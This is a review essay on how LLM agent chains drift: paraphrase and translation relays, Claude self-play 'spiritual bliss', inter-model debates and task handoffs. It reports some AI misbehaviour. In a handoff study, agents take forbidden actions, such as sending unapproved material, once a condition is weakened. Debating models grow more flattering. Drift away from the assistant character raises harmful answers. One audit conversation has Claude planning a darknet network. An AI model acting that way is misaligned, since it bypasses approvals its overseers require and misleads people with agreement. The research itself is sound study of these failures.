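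Readers found the texts about sweeteners more credible after they had passed through the chains. On a seven-point scale, the rating of a hedged text rose from 3.78 to 4.42 and that of an assertive one from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers also found the level of confidence more appropriate. But the original texts are unnatural. The hedged one opens with the idea that it is "perhaps theoretically possible" to view sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar", and almost any editor would have made it more believable. The other surveys did not measure credibility, so the finding that chains make texts seem more trustworthy comes from this topic alone.

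Most other ratings fell. Readers of the final message about the campus speaker were less likely to agree that the text presented both sides fairly (4.46, down from 6.46), and readers of the final message about data felt that they understood the issue less well. The posts seemed less genuine. Readers' support for the library project and for hosting the speaker hardly changed.

The readers saw only one final message for each original, although the researchers had 100 chains to choose from. Some of those messages were odd, such as the one about the new job, which contained the invented housing search. No group read a summary from the first hop, so the surveys cannot show what the other 99 hops added.

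### What the instruction asks for

The model was told to share the important parts, so it is following instructions when it drops a quotation, a minor percentage or a hedge, or shortens a debate to its headings. The messages stopped shrinking at around 50 words, which suggests that the model treats everything in a short message as important. The paper's appendices contain no chains with a different instruction, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the model's own tendencies. They also contain no chains with another model.

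Language models also did much of the scoring, with some noise. When the judge in the study of viewpoints rated the same original text repeatedly, its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.65. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored certainty with a measure from *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), which Ghafouri co-wrote. The best model in that paper was typically off by about one point. Averaging over 100 chains reduces random errors, but it would not correct a tendency to give all short, plain texts the same score. Such a tendency would make the convergence look stronger than it is.

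The researchers also claim too much when they write that such outcomes "cannot be predicted from single-step behavior". With a frozen model and a fixed instruction, the behaviour at a single hop determines the whole chain, so a test of single hops might predict the outcome if it included enough messages written by the model itself.

Other experiments confirm that instructions matter. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025), agents, each given one of 21 personas, relayed ten news articles over 30 hops. Chains of medical experts or neutral news curators kept the facts, while chains of lifestyle influencers or political partisans increasingly distorted them. Most chains with randomly mixed personas ended up in a category the researchers call propaganda. A likely reason is that a careful agent cannot restore a fact that an earlier agent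 changed. Relays whose agents must preserve every fact are a better guide to agents that carry out a task. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) studies such relays, which a later section covers.

### A hundred rounds of translation

A translator has no licence to leave anything out. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles published in 2024. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the other languages were French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese and Thai. One news article changed as follows when Llama translated it through Thai:

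| Round | Who is involved | What happens | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver | Slabs fall off his lorry and he has to pay a fine | A wrecked car worth £50,000 |
| 2 | A lorry driver | A stone slab falls off and he has to pay a fine | A damaged car worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus | A large rock comes loose and the bus gets a fine | A fine of $50,000 |
| 50 | A bus | A rock hits the bus and there is an explosion | Compensation of $50,000 |
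| 100 | A small car | A rock hits the car and there is an explosion | Compensation of $50,000 |

The text barely gets shorter, but it now describes the offender as the victim. The number 50,000 is all that remains of the original facts, and it now refers to something else.

To measure such errors, the researchers split each translation into small claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each claim against the original. By their measure of decline, news articles lost accuracy four to five times as fast through Thai as through French, and Mistral did worse than Llama. (They report average gradients as steep as −0.040. These cannot be losses per round over all 100 rounds, since a score between 0 and 1 cannot fall that far, so they are useful only for comparison.)

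Results for German and Dutch were about as good as for French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that models make more errors in languages that were rare in their training data. But these languages also differ more from English, which could also explain the errors, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Some chains picked Llama or Mistral at random for each translation. They lost accuracy about as fast when translating through Thai alone as through French and Thai. With both languages, about 6% of the claims in the text were still correct after ten rounds, and 4% after 100. Adding German and Chinese made the early loss slightly faster, and adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, made it slightly slower, but all three versions ended at 4%.

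The texts in these chains drifted away from their originals, but the experiments don't show whether they drifted toward an attractor. Mohamed and colleagues compared each text only with its own original, so they did not test whether unrelated articles ended up alike. Some translation chains do settle. In examples from Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly translated sentences into French and back, and the wording soon stopped changing or alternated between nearly identical versions.

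In a smaller test, Llama, Mistral and Gemma rephrased 30 news articles 100 times, with instructions to preserve all of the meaning. Accuracy fell here too, and was still falling at the end. Models of this size, at least, can therefore lose facts even when they aren't told to pick out the important parts.

### Lower temperatures and stricter prompts

Mohamed and colleagues tested two remedies with Llama, again on 30 news articles. The first was to lower the temperature in the French chains. Accuracy kept falling at a temperature of 1, but with almost no randomness it fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed nearly constant.

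One of the articles concerns fines that the football body UEFA imposed after spectators booed the English and Irish anthems. At the lowest temperature, all these details remained after 100 rounds. At 0.75, the anthems themselves had become offensive, and at 1 the fines followed unspecified "incidents". A low temperature makes the chain settle sooner but does not make the translation correct, so an early mistake would stay in the text as reliably as a fact. The researchers tested the effect of temperature only with French, where the damage was small to begin with.

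The second remedy was a stricter prompt. A bare request to translate did worst. The main experiment's prompt, which asked the model to preserve the meaning, did better, and a prompt that also forbade adding, omitting or modifying any detail did best. The researchers show the improvement in graphs but do not give its size.

Methods that preserve facts may not preserve certainty. When Belem and colleagues removed the randomness from their models, the models changed a sentence's certainty 9% to 20% more often, mostly making it more certain. A prompt to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the same level of certainty helped somewhat, reducing the share of scientific paraphrases that changed in certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%.

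Only the instruction about certainty removed the bias, making increases and decreases about equally common. In a long chain, this could matter more than the modest drop in the total number of changes, because a bias accumulates while changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Belem and colleagues tested the prompt only on single rewrites.

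## Long conversations between two models

In the chains described so far, each agent read one message and wrote the next. When two models converse, they take turns, and each reads the whole conversation before it replies. The model writing the thirtieth message has read all 29 before it, including 14 of its own.

This history can either limit drift or add to it. The opening question stays in view, so a model can return to it at any time, whereas a relay loses whatever one agent leaves out. But the model's own earlier replies also stay in view, and language models tend to continue the patterns in their input. After twenty enthusiastic messages, the most likely continuation is another enthusiastic message. The transcript also only grows, so it never returns to an earlier state. The argument that a chain has a single long-run distribution therefore doesn't apply directly, since it assumed that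 each agent reads only the latest text.

Unlike a chain of paraphrases, a long conversation between two models usually has no source text to preserve. If the models are free to talk about anything, changing the subject is not an error. Researchers therefore study where such conversations end up, often using self-play, in which both speakers are copies of the same model.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

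Anthropic reported the best-known case in the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Opus 4 (May 2025). It connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Then they thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most of the conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or silence. One ended with "Namaste" and stage directions such as "[Perfect stillness]". Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and writes that it emerged without intentional training.

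*'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, a later forum post, gives a rate of about 100% for the whole sequence. Anthropic reports 90–100% only for the turn to philosophy, and says that "most" conversations reached the cosmic themes.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, on average 96 times, and "eternal" in all but one. Emoji use varied much more between conversations, with praying hands appearing in 42.5% of them and a spiral in 16.5%. The spiral's average of 15 per conversation comes almost entirely from one conversation that contained 2,725 of them.

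These conversations are weak evidence of an attractor because they all started in nearly the same place. In one printed example, the first message is a question about what it is like to be an AI. Better evidence comes from automated safety tests, in which Claude had a task or role and talked to an auditor. About 13% of these conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, Claude began by planning a criminal network on the darknet and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." The other 87% did not reach that state in that time, so a task usually prevented it.

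Reaching this state also seems to depend on the copies having to keep talking. When they could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual part. A team of agents with a clear stopping point might therefore never reach it.

### A small leaning returned slightly stronger

Scott Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, attributes the pattern to a tiny bias that accumulates. He compares it to experiments in which people asked ChatGPT to copy a picture, then copy the result, and so on. The people pictured eventually turned into monstrous caricatures of black people. He argues that if ChatGPT has a slight bias toward adding diversity, each copy exaggerates the previous one a little, until after hundreds of copies only the effect of the bias remains.

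He thinks Claude's bias comes from its character. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the kind of person who best fits that description is "kind of a hippie". The bias has no detectable effect when someone asks Claude about flatworm genetics, but it grows when Claude talks to itself with nothing to ground the conversation.

Drift could come from small changes that compound. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the message before it, no single exchange would look unusual, but the 30th reply would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening message.

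Accumulation fits the later part of the conversations better than the beginning. The copies turned to consciousness almost at once, so in this setting the leaning was already strong before anything could accumulate. A simpler explanation for why they chose the subject is that two AI systems without a task have little else in common to talk about, which would also explain why Claude's other slight biases don't take over instead. Accumulation could still plausibly explain how a discussion of consciousness turns into silence and spirals.

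Researchers could test the account by giving Claude prepared messages that range from dry to rapturous and scoring its replies. If the leaning accumulates, each reply should be slightly more spiritual than the message it answers. If even dry messages get rapturous replies, the drift doesn't require accumulation. A second test would replace one copy with a partner that always answers in a friendly but sober tone. If Claude still drifted toward bliss, the cause could not be two copies reinforcing each other. A third test would show each copy only the latest message, to separate the effect of that message from the effect of the earlier conversation.

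### Other models and later versions of Claude

*models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a forum post from early 2026, describes self-play with many models. Each pair talked for 30 turns, starting from five openings such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" The models developed different habits:

- GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and procedures and kept refining them.
- Grok moved from concrete topics to a mixture of technical and spiritual language, followed by a farewell that never finished.
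- Claude models discussed what it is like to be an AI, then spent 30–50% of the conversation saying goodbye.

The habits were hard to suppress. When copies of GPT-5.2 had to talk about climbing, the conversation turned into advice on settling arguments about grades, and they eventually kept repeating "Grades are local" to each other. A long instruction not to design systems also failed, and by turn 22 the copies had built another decision procedure. They stayed on climbing only when given both the topic and the instruction, which worked in all three runs.

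The post used five nearly identical openings for each model, so it is better evidence that models differ than that each one always ends up in the same place. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are also less certain because, as a commenter pointed out, its copies talked from the start as if both were AIs, which suggests that their instructions were not the ones the post reports.

Conversations can also get stuck in loops that are neither spiritual nor especially characteristic of one model. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two different models talked for up to 25 turns, starting from each of 50 opening sentences. In 35 of the conversations, they ended up copying each other's last message, and the other 15 finished without a loop. Long conversations also don't always drift far from where they start. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*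 (2026) examined 15 open-ended runs of hundreds of rounds each. The messages became less varied than Reddit discussions on the same topics, but they stayed fairly close in meaning to the first ten rounds.

The spiritual bliss pattern also appears in a later Claude model and in models from other companies. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran 60-message conversations with copies of six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached phases of it. This weakens any explanation that depends on Anthropic's choices, although other companies also train their models to be warm and helpful. Newer models' training text may also have included descriptions of the pattern.

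The tendency may have weakened in later Claude models. *Section 5*, an online summary of the welfare chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), reports less spiritual behaviour than in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That comparison comes from an automated audit, though, and two copies of the model talking to each other might still behave as before.

*Mapping LLM Attractor States* (Bricknell, 2026) looked for attractors by giving DeepSeek V3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public chat collection, each with an added request to describe, in its rawest form, which part of it felt "most alive". The answers fell into five clusters. A simple program given only the conversation predicted the cluster moderately well, scoring 0.505 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

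These clusters are probably not attractors. Each conversation got only one answer, so nothing could converge, and the content of the conversation partly determined the cluster. One cluster was "sensual" because about a fifth of the conversations were nearly pornographic. A commenter also objected that the unusual question may have created the clusters, and suggested repeating the experiment with a plainer question.

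### Drifting away from the assistant

The self-play survey proposes another explanation for these endings. A long conversation with itself is unlike anything a model saw in the training that made it an assistant, so the model may fall back on the habits of the base model, such as repetition. The published intermediate versions of OLMo, an open model, allow a partial check. Early in assistant training, the copies mostly repeated stock phrases, as the theory predicts. But the meditative style became most common much later. By step 2,300 of the reinforcement learning stage, which rewards a model for good answers, four of five conversations consisted of lines like "Just being. Together." If this style came from the base model, it should have been more common early on. Five conversations per version is a small sample, but the result suggests that assistant training can also contribute to these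 endings.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact way to describe a model's departure from its usual character. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it writes. They subtracted the average activations for all the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles that of its usual assistant character.

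When the researchers pushed the activations far away from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. In base models, pushing toward the assistant end made spiritual or religious purposes less common in the text. So mysticism may be part of the other end of the axis, and a model that drifts far enough from its usual character might become mystical without any specific bias toward spirituality.

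Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversations cause such drift by having other models play users with invented backgrounds in chats of up to 15 turns. The tested models hardly moved in conversations about code or writing, but they moved well away from the assistant end in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in philosophical ones about AI itself. All three drifted this way, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

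The drift may be mostly a response to the latest message rather than a gradual process inside the model. The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. In self-play, each copy writes what the other reads next, so the two could keep each other far from the assistant end. But in these experiments the simulated users already had a topic to pursue, and their messages also depended on the earlier conversation.

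Lu and colleagues did not study self-play, so the link to spiritual bliss remains a hypothesis. Their method for preventing drift, which stops the activations from moving past a chosen point on the axis, could test it. The method reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful character, without making the models less capable. If two copies of an open model still reached the bliss state with this limit in place, drift along the axis would not be the explanation.

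Harmful answers also became more likely as models drifted, with a correlation of 0.39–0.52 between a model's distance from the assistant end and its rate of harmful answers to the next question. Yet Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that models gave safe answers more often after a conversation with themselves, and gave the most aligned answers overall after reaching the bliss state. These findings can both be right, because distance from the assistant doesn't show which character the model has taken on. Lu and colleagues note that an angel and a demon are about equally far away.

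### Debates on twenty topics

Ko and Geiping (2026) studied how models behave when they have something to discuss, which an open invitation to talk about anything cannot show. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, they ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including the death penalty, school uniforms and Pokémon GO. In the instructions, they told one model that it believed in the case for a proposal and the other that it believed in the case against. Some debates were between copies of one model and some between different models.

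Ko and Geiping turned every message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. The result shows how the message differs from others on the same topic. In self-play, the models' messages started close together but ended in different regions of the embedding space. The same happened when both copies had a neutral role, when the researchers repeated some debates, and when they used a different embedding method.

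Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 on one of their measures as a sign that models are separated, but a score above 1 does not show this. For each model, the measure divides the average squared distance between its final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own. Distances between two groups always include the spread within each group, so the score cannot fall below 1, and two models with identical distributions would score 2. All eight models in self-play scored between 1.50 and 4.08. Ko and Geiping's two-dimensional map gives better evidence of separation, because the variance between the models' average positions on it was 5 to 15 times the variance within each model.

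So the models have characteristic ways of ending a debate, but it is less clear whether these are attractors. Because the researchers subtracted the topic averages, a shared region means that debates about zoos and the death penalty departed from the usual message on their topic in a similar direction, not that they ended up alike. The remaining differences between topics shrank during the conversation for three models and grew for the other five, including both Claude models. For those five, the results are clearer evidence of a recognizable direction of drift than of convergence on one place.

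### When different models meet

Ko and Geiping then compared debates between two different models with debates in which each model talked to itself. Across 17 pairs, the two models ended an average of 23.6% closer together when they debated each other. The results ranged from 68.0% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to 1.3% farther apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

Some of this would happen even if neither model changed its habits. In mixed pairs, the two final messages come from the same debate and respond to the same points, whereas in self-play they come from separate debates. A fairer comparison would take each message from a different mixed debate on the same topic. One pair, Grok and Qwen 3.5, also counts twice, so there are 16 different pairs.

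To find out which model moves more, the researchers draw a line from the place where model A ends in self-play to the place where model B ends. The partnerward pull is how far along this line A ends up when it debates B:

α = (*m* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|²

Here *a* and *b* are the two self-play endings, and *m* is A's ending in the mixed debate. A pull of 0 means A made no progress toward B, and a pull of 1 means it moved the full distance. α ignores any sideways movement. The table gives each model's average.

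| Model | Partnerward pull | Different partners |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 1 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 5 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 5 |

GPT-4.1 nano appears to be the easiest to influence, but it was paired with only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its response to Claude or Grok is unknown. Claude Haiku's low figure is much more reliable because it comes from conversations with five partners.

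These numbers are hard to interpret as amounts of influence, because chance alone produces a positive pull. If A and B were the same model and had no effect on each other, the three endings would be random draws from the same distribution. On average, the third would be as close to the second as to the first, so the expected pull would be 0.5. For models that differ, chance would produce a lower pull, but rarely 0. Ko and Geiping estimate how much sideways movement to expect from ordinary variation (0.752, compared with 0.817 observed), but they give no such baseline for the pull.

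The difference between two partners' pulls is more informative because part of the chance effect cancels out. Gemini Flash moved toward Claude Haiku by 0.484 more than Haiku moved toward it. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because Gemini's final messages varied much less than Haiku's in self-play, which would make Gemini look harder to move. Haiku also clearly influenced Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Grok more than they influenced it. With Qwen, the difference was only 0.042 and its interval includes zero, although Ko and Geiping write that Haiku dominated all its partners. The repeated pair gave similar results both times, with Qwen influencing Grok more than the reverse by 0.227 and 0.264.

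Because models can influence each other unequally, a mixed team may not behave like the average of its members. Similarly, Perez and colleagues' mixed rewriting chains did not always settle between the two models' positions.

### Which habits spread

Another language model scored the debates for traits such as agreement, flattery and comments about the conversation itself. The researchers compared each model's scores when debating a given partner with its scores in self-play. Claude Haiku made its partners comment more on the conversation, which was also its own most distinctive habit. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering. Some of Haiku's partners also used more bold type, referred more often to being an AI, and wrote more about ending the conversation.

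In a debate about banning cell phones, Haiku remarked that the two models had moved from debate to collaboration and asked whether they had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini Flash Lite called this a "critical metacognitive insight" and repeated the point. It is unclear whether Gemini had picked up a habit or was just answering the question. Giving Gemini a new partner halfway through, with the earlier messages still in context, would help distinguish these explanations.

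Across the debates, agreement with the previous message rose from an average of 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, on a scale from −1 to 1. Positivity also rose, while rebuttals and hedges became rarer. The warmth in Claude's conversations with itself may therefore be an extreme case of what many models do, even when their instructions tell them to disagree. The spiritual themes need a separate explanation, since Claude Haiku's debates turned into conversations about the conversation rather than about spiritual themes.

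### Whether opinions become extreme

A debate can become friendlier without either side changing its position. After every turn, Ko and Geiping had each model rate six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). When both copies had a neutral role, each model settled at its own level. Grok was more supportive of the proposals, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint. These leanings did not regularly become more extreme, which counts against assuming that any leaning will grow if a conversation lasts long enough.

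However, the results seem to average over the 20 topics. If a model came to strongly favour some proposals and strongly oppose others, its average would stay near the middle. Measuring how far each opinion is from neutral would show whether this happened.

Debates between different models did not always produce a compromise. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral whichever side they were on. Some GPT models that began as opponents became supporters, while Grok kept a strong position throughout. Grok's messages for and against a proposal came to resemble each other while the stated opinions stayed apart, so someone who measured only text similarity would have wrongly concluded that the opinions agreed.

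## Relay experiments in which agents carry task facts or judgments

An agent that takes over a job needs specific information from the handoff, such as a deadline, a missing approval or a verdict. Relaying such information leaves a model less freedom than a conversation or a story does, and researchers can often check each item against a known answer. Some of these relays barely drift. In one, the agents moved partway back toward what their own evidence suggested. Other relays lost most of the information, usually for reasons that have little to do with attractors.

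### Twelve facts over six hops

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, independent researcher Sicheng Zeng passed short briefs about software migrations, technical incidents and logistics along a chain of agents. A program wrote each brief from twelve invented facts, such as who owns a ticket, how many days remain, and which change has to come first. Each agent read only the previous agent's message and had to write out the complete brief again. After each agent's turn, another model answered twelve questions using only that agent's message, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

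The messages took one of five formats:

- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word
- JSON, a common format for structured data, with six fixed headings such as "people" and "prohibitions"
- lines that each give a subject, a relation and an object
- lines that each pair a label with a value, with no fixed set of labels

With the stronger of the two models, the format hardly mattered. At least 97.3% of the facts survived six hops in every format, and all twelve facts survived in all 100 briefs written in prose with the extra instruction. Only in free prose did losses continue after the first message, and they amounted to just 0.4 percentage points. By contrast, the agents in *Lost Before Translation*, which had to select what was important, dropped most of the library article's details.

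Zeng also asked each agent to first say which element of the handoff was most urgent and why. The agents wrote 24–53% more, but the share of facts that survived rose or fell by less than two percentage points.

The strong model, which Zeng names only in an appendix, was DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also graded the messages, so it might have found its own wording easier to read. A simpler check that searched for the exact wording of each fact gave similar results, as did an incomplete rerun with MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

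### Losses at the first hop and losses in transit

The weaker model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a home computer. It lost facts in every format, but at different stages:

| Format | Facts correct after hop 1 | Lost over the next five hops | Correct after hop 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with the extra instruction | 96% | 14.5 points | 82% |
| JSON | 80% | 4.7 points | 75% |
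| Labels and values | 77% | 14.2 points | 62% |
| Subject, relation, object | 82% | 20.7 points | 61% |

Rewriting a paragraph as JSON under six headings is hard for such a small model, so it lost a fifth of the facts at the first hop. After that, it mostly had to copy each heading and its contents, and it lost few more facts. Prose with the extra instruction was easy to write, but the model had to compose it again at each hop and kept making mistakes. JSON therefore rose from fourth to second among the five formats.

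The labelled lines lost about as much as JSON at the first hop, then lost facts three times as fast. This makes it less likely that JSON's later losses were slower just because it had already lost all the difficult facts. Zeng suggests that fixed headings give each fact a permanent place. The experiment included only one format of this kind, so the model's familiarity with JSON could also explain the result.

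Zeng extrapolates that JSON would overtake the instructed prose after nine or ten hops if each format kept losing facts at its earlier rate. JSON might overtake it sooner, because by the exact-wording check the two formats were almost level after six hops, at 80.0% for JSON and 81.5% for prose.

By the exact-wording check, the weak model kept 81.5% of the facts with the extra one-sentence instruction and 70.7% without it. Free prose also had the largest loss in transit, at 21.8 points. The instruction slowed the loss considerably but did not stop it, while the strong model needed almost no help. It is uncertain how much of this difference is due to strength in general, because the two models also differ in developer, numerical precision and the software that ran them.

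### A planted error

Zeng also tested whether a relay would repair a mistake. After the third hop with the weak model, a program replaced the owner's name with another plausible name, for example "Felix Okafor" with "Hassan Petrov". The chain then continued in two copies, one with each name. This was possible in 164 of 200 chains, because the others had already lost the name.

After three hops, the false name survived in 83–100% of the chains, depending on the format. The true name survived about as often in the other copy of the brief (86–100%). The false name did not detectably damage the other eleven facts, although the data are consistent with a loss of up to 13 points for free prose. Zeng calls the relay faithful but not corrective, and acknowledges that no agent could have corrected the false name because nothing else in the brief contradicted it.

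This was also a small test for an attractor, since the two copies started with different names and the names stayed different. But nothing favored Okafor over Petrov, so the chain had hardly any bias to accumulate. Zeng used invented values to keep the grading model from answering from general knowledge, which also meant that the relaying model's training gave it little bias toward other values. A harder test would be a brief that moves a secure website to port 444, when nearly all such sites use port 443. If 444 changed to 443 along the way, and a brief that started with 443 stayed the same, the relay would have an attractor that Zeng's facts could not reveal.

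### Relays whose agents transform the message

Zeng contrasts the strong model's results with a sharp drop in accuracy that Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) reported in the first version of *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They tested GPT-4.1 mini on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. A single agent answered 90.7% correctly. Relays of two, three and five agents scored 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%, while guessing would give 25%.

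Nearly three quarters of the loss occurred between one agent and two, and adding a third did no measurable harm. In the three-agent relay, the first agent had to analyse the question in two or three paragraphs and was told not to answer it. The second reasoned about the options using only that analysis, and the third chose a letter using only the second agent's message. If the analysis left out the four options, no later agent could recover them. Most of the drop therefore came from forbidding the only agent that could read the question to answer it.

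In another version, the agents passed on a probability for each of the four options. On a subset of 50 questions, this relay scored 75.2% with three agents, compared with 58.1% for prose. Ao and colleagues attribute the gain to the more structured message. But giving these probabilities amounts to answering the question, which the first agent in the prose relay was not supposed to do. Letting that agent name its preferred answer in prose would show whether the gain comes from the structure or from passing on an answer.

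Their mathematical results are more general. If no agent adds new information, a relay cannot do better on average than an ideal decision maker who sees everything the first agent saw. Under one standard method of scoring probabilities, the total loss is the sum of the losses at each handoff, none of which can be negative. These results limit how well a relay can perform but do not predict a collapse, because a handoff that preserves everything relevant adds no loss. A reviewer might recover lost information by running a test or consulting a source, but not by only rereading the final message.

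### Notes written from other notes

Zeng's first message contained all the facts. In practice, an agent often has to hand over a job before it knows which facts matter. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied this with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. One game shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials, one button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but the screen explains none of this. The rules of each game fit into 300 characters. Every model that received them scored at least 4.6 out of 5, so none of the games was too hard for a model that knew the rules.

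Eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. The starting position changed every round, so the notes had to convey rules, not just a list of moves. For comparison, a single agent played all eight rounds and remembered everything.

All six models learned less in the chain than alone. In the last four rounds, GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, averaged 4.12 in the chain and 4.57 alone. For four of the models, a chain of eight agents ended at about the level a single agent had reached after four rounds. The weakest was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a later version of the model that had relayed Zeng's briefs almost perfectly, so a model can copy facts well and still be poor at passing on what it has learned.

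To find the cause, Liu changed what the agents could read. These are the average scores of GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its chains did worst compared with a single agent:

| What a new agent received | What the note's writer could read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every round so far | 3.47 |
| The record of every earlier round | No note | 4.29 |
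| Nothing, because one agent played all the rounds | No note | 4.24 |

Changing agents did no harm. Condensing the record into one short note did some harm, but most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one rather than from the full record. Picking the ten worst games probably exaggerates this effect, since some of those chains will have done badly by chance. But over all 56 games, letting the writer read the full record still recovered about 60% of the loss.

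Liu's explanation is that some rules only become apparent after several rounds. An agent sees a lamp blink, cannot tell what it means and leaves it out of the note. The next agent sees a different lamp blink and has nothing to compare it with. The notes fit this account. In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, a fact that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The next note also repeated 60% of mistakes and corrected 16%, even though every agent played a new round that might have exposed them.

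Better instructions hardly helped. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.98 on the ten games when Liu told the writers to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when they had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Zeng's instruction had worked because the message already contained the facts and the model only needed to keep them. Lengthening the note to 1,500 characters helped more, raising the score to 3.83, probably because it made room for observations that were still unexplained.

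Liu connects the loss to Griffiths and Kalish's theory, in which chains lose the evidence and drift toward the prior. The experiment fits the first part but offers less support for the second, because only about 5% of the facts in the two strongest models' late notes were wrong, and the chains were on average still improving in the last round. The games also use made-up words so that models cannot rely on what they already know. On the ten hardest games, 18% of the claims in GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes were false. Comparing these claims across separate chains would show whether the chains tend toward the same false theory.

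### When a requirement becomes a remark

Agents can also pass on a fact but lose what follows from it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models office tasks with an unmet condition. In one, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor, but the security team has not approved it. A reviewing agent notices this, but the handoff mentions the approval only as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent asks to send the summary.

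No agent took a forbidden action when the researchers passed the condition on directly, but 60.8% did when the handoff left the condition for someone else to deal with. Compressing the message over several stages weakened the condition in 97.2% of handoffs, although only 31.9% of these runs led to a forbidden action.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary relays. The researchers chose framings likely to weaken a condition, such as an existing plan or repeated assurances of low risk. The acting agent had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and did not have to stop for a mere caveat. The stages of compression were also simulated within a single response rather than carried out by a chain of separate agents. The study does establish that checking whether a message still mentions a fact is not enough.

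The researchers then repaired 64 damaged handoffs. When they restored the full condition, including what was missing, who could approve it and what to do in the meantime, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the acting agent to check its authorization reduced them to 1.6%, but nearly all the handoffs remained damaged. A later agent that relied on the same message without that instruction could still make a mistake, so a correct final action does not prove that the earlier messages were accurate and complete.

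### Political comments shown to the first agent

Unlike a name or an approval, a judgment is something the receiving agent can form for itself. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) used 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 recall campaigns, in which voters decided whether to remove officials from office. Chains of three agents judged whether each official should be removed. The chains used nine combinations of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose training data ended before the votes.

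Every agent received the same official evidence, taken from Wikipedia and the officials' own Facebook posts. The first agent also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall. It then gave a stance on a seven-point scale, its confidence and a reason, and the next agent received all three. The researchers converted the stances to a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to 1 (strongly in favour), so one step is 0.33. They measured the effect of the comments by comparing each chain with an identical one in which no agent saw them.

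The comments shifted the first agent by 0.171, about half a step. The shift fell to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, less than half its original size. A set of comments against recall had a smaller effect, which also shrank, from 0.066 to 0.047. The models differed widely at the first position, where Claude shifted by 0.28 and Gemini by only 0.07, but the researchers found no sign that the order of the models mattered.

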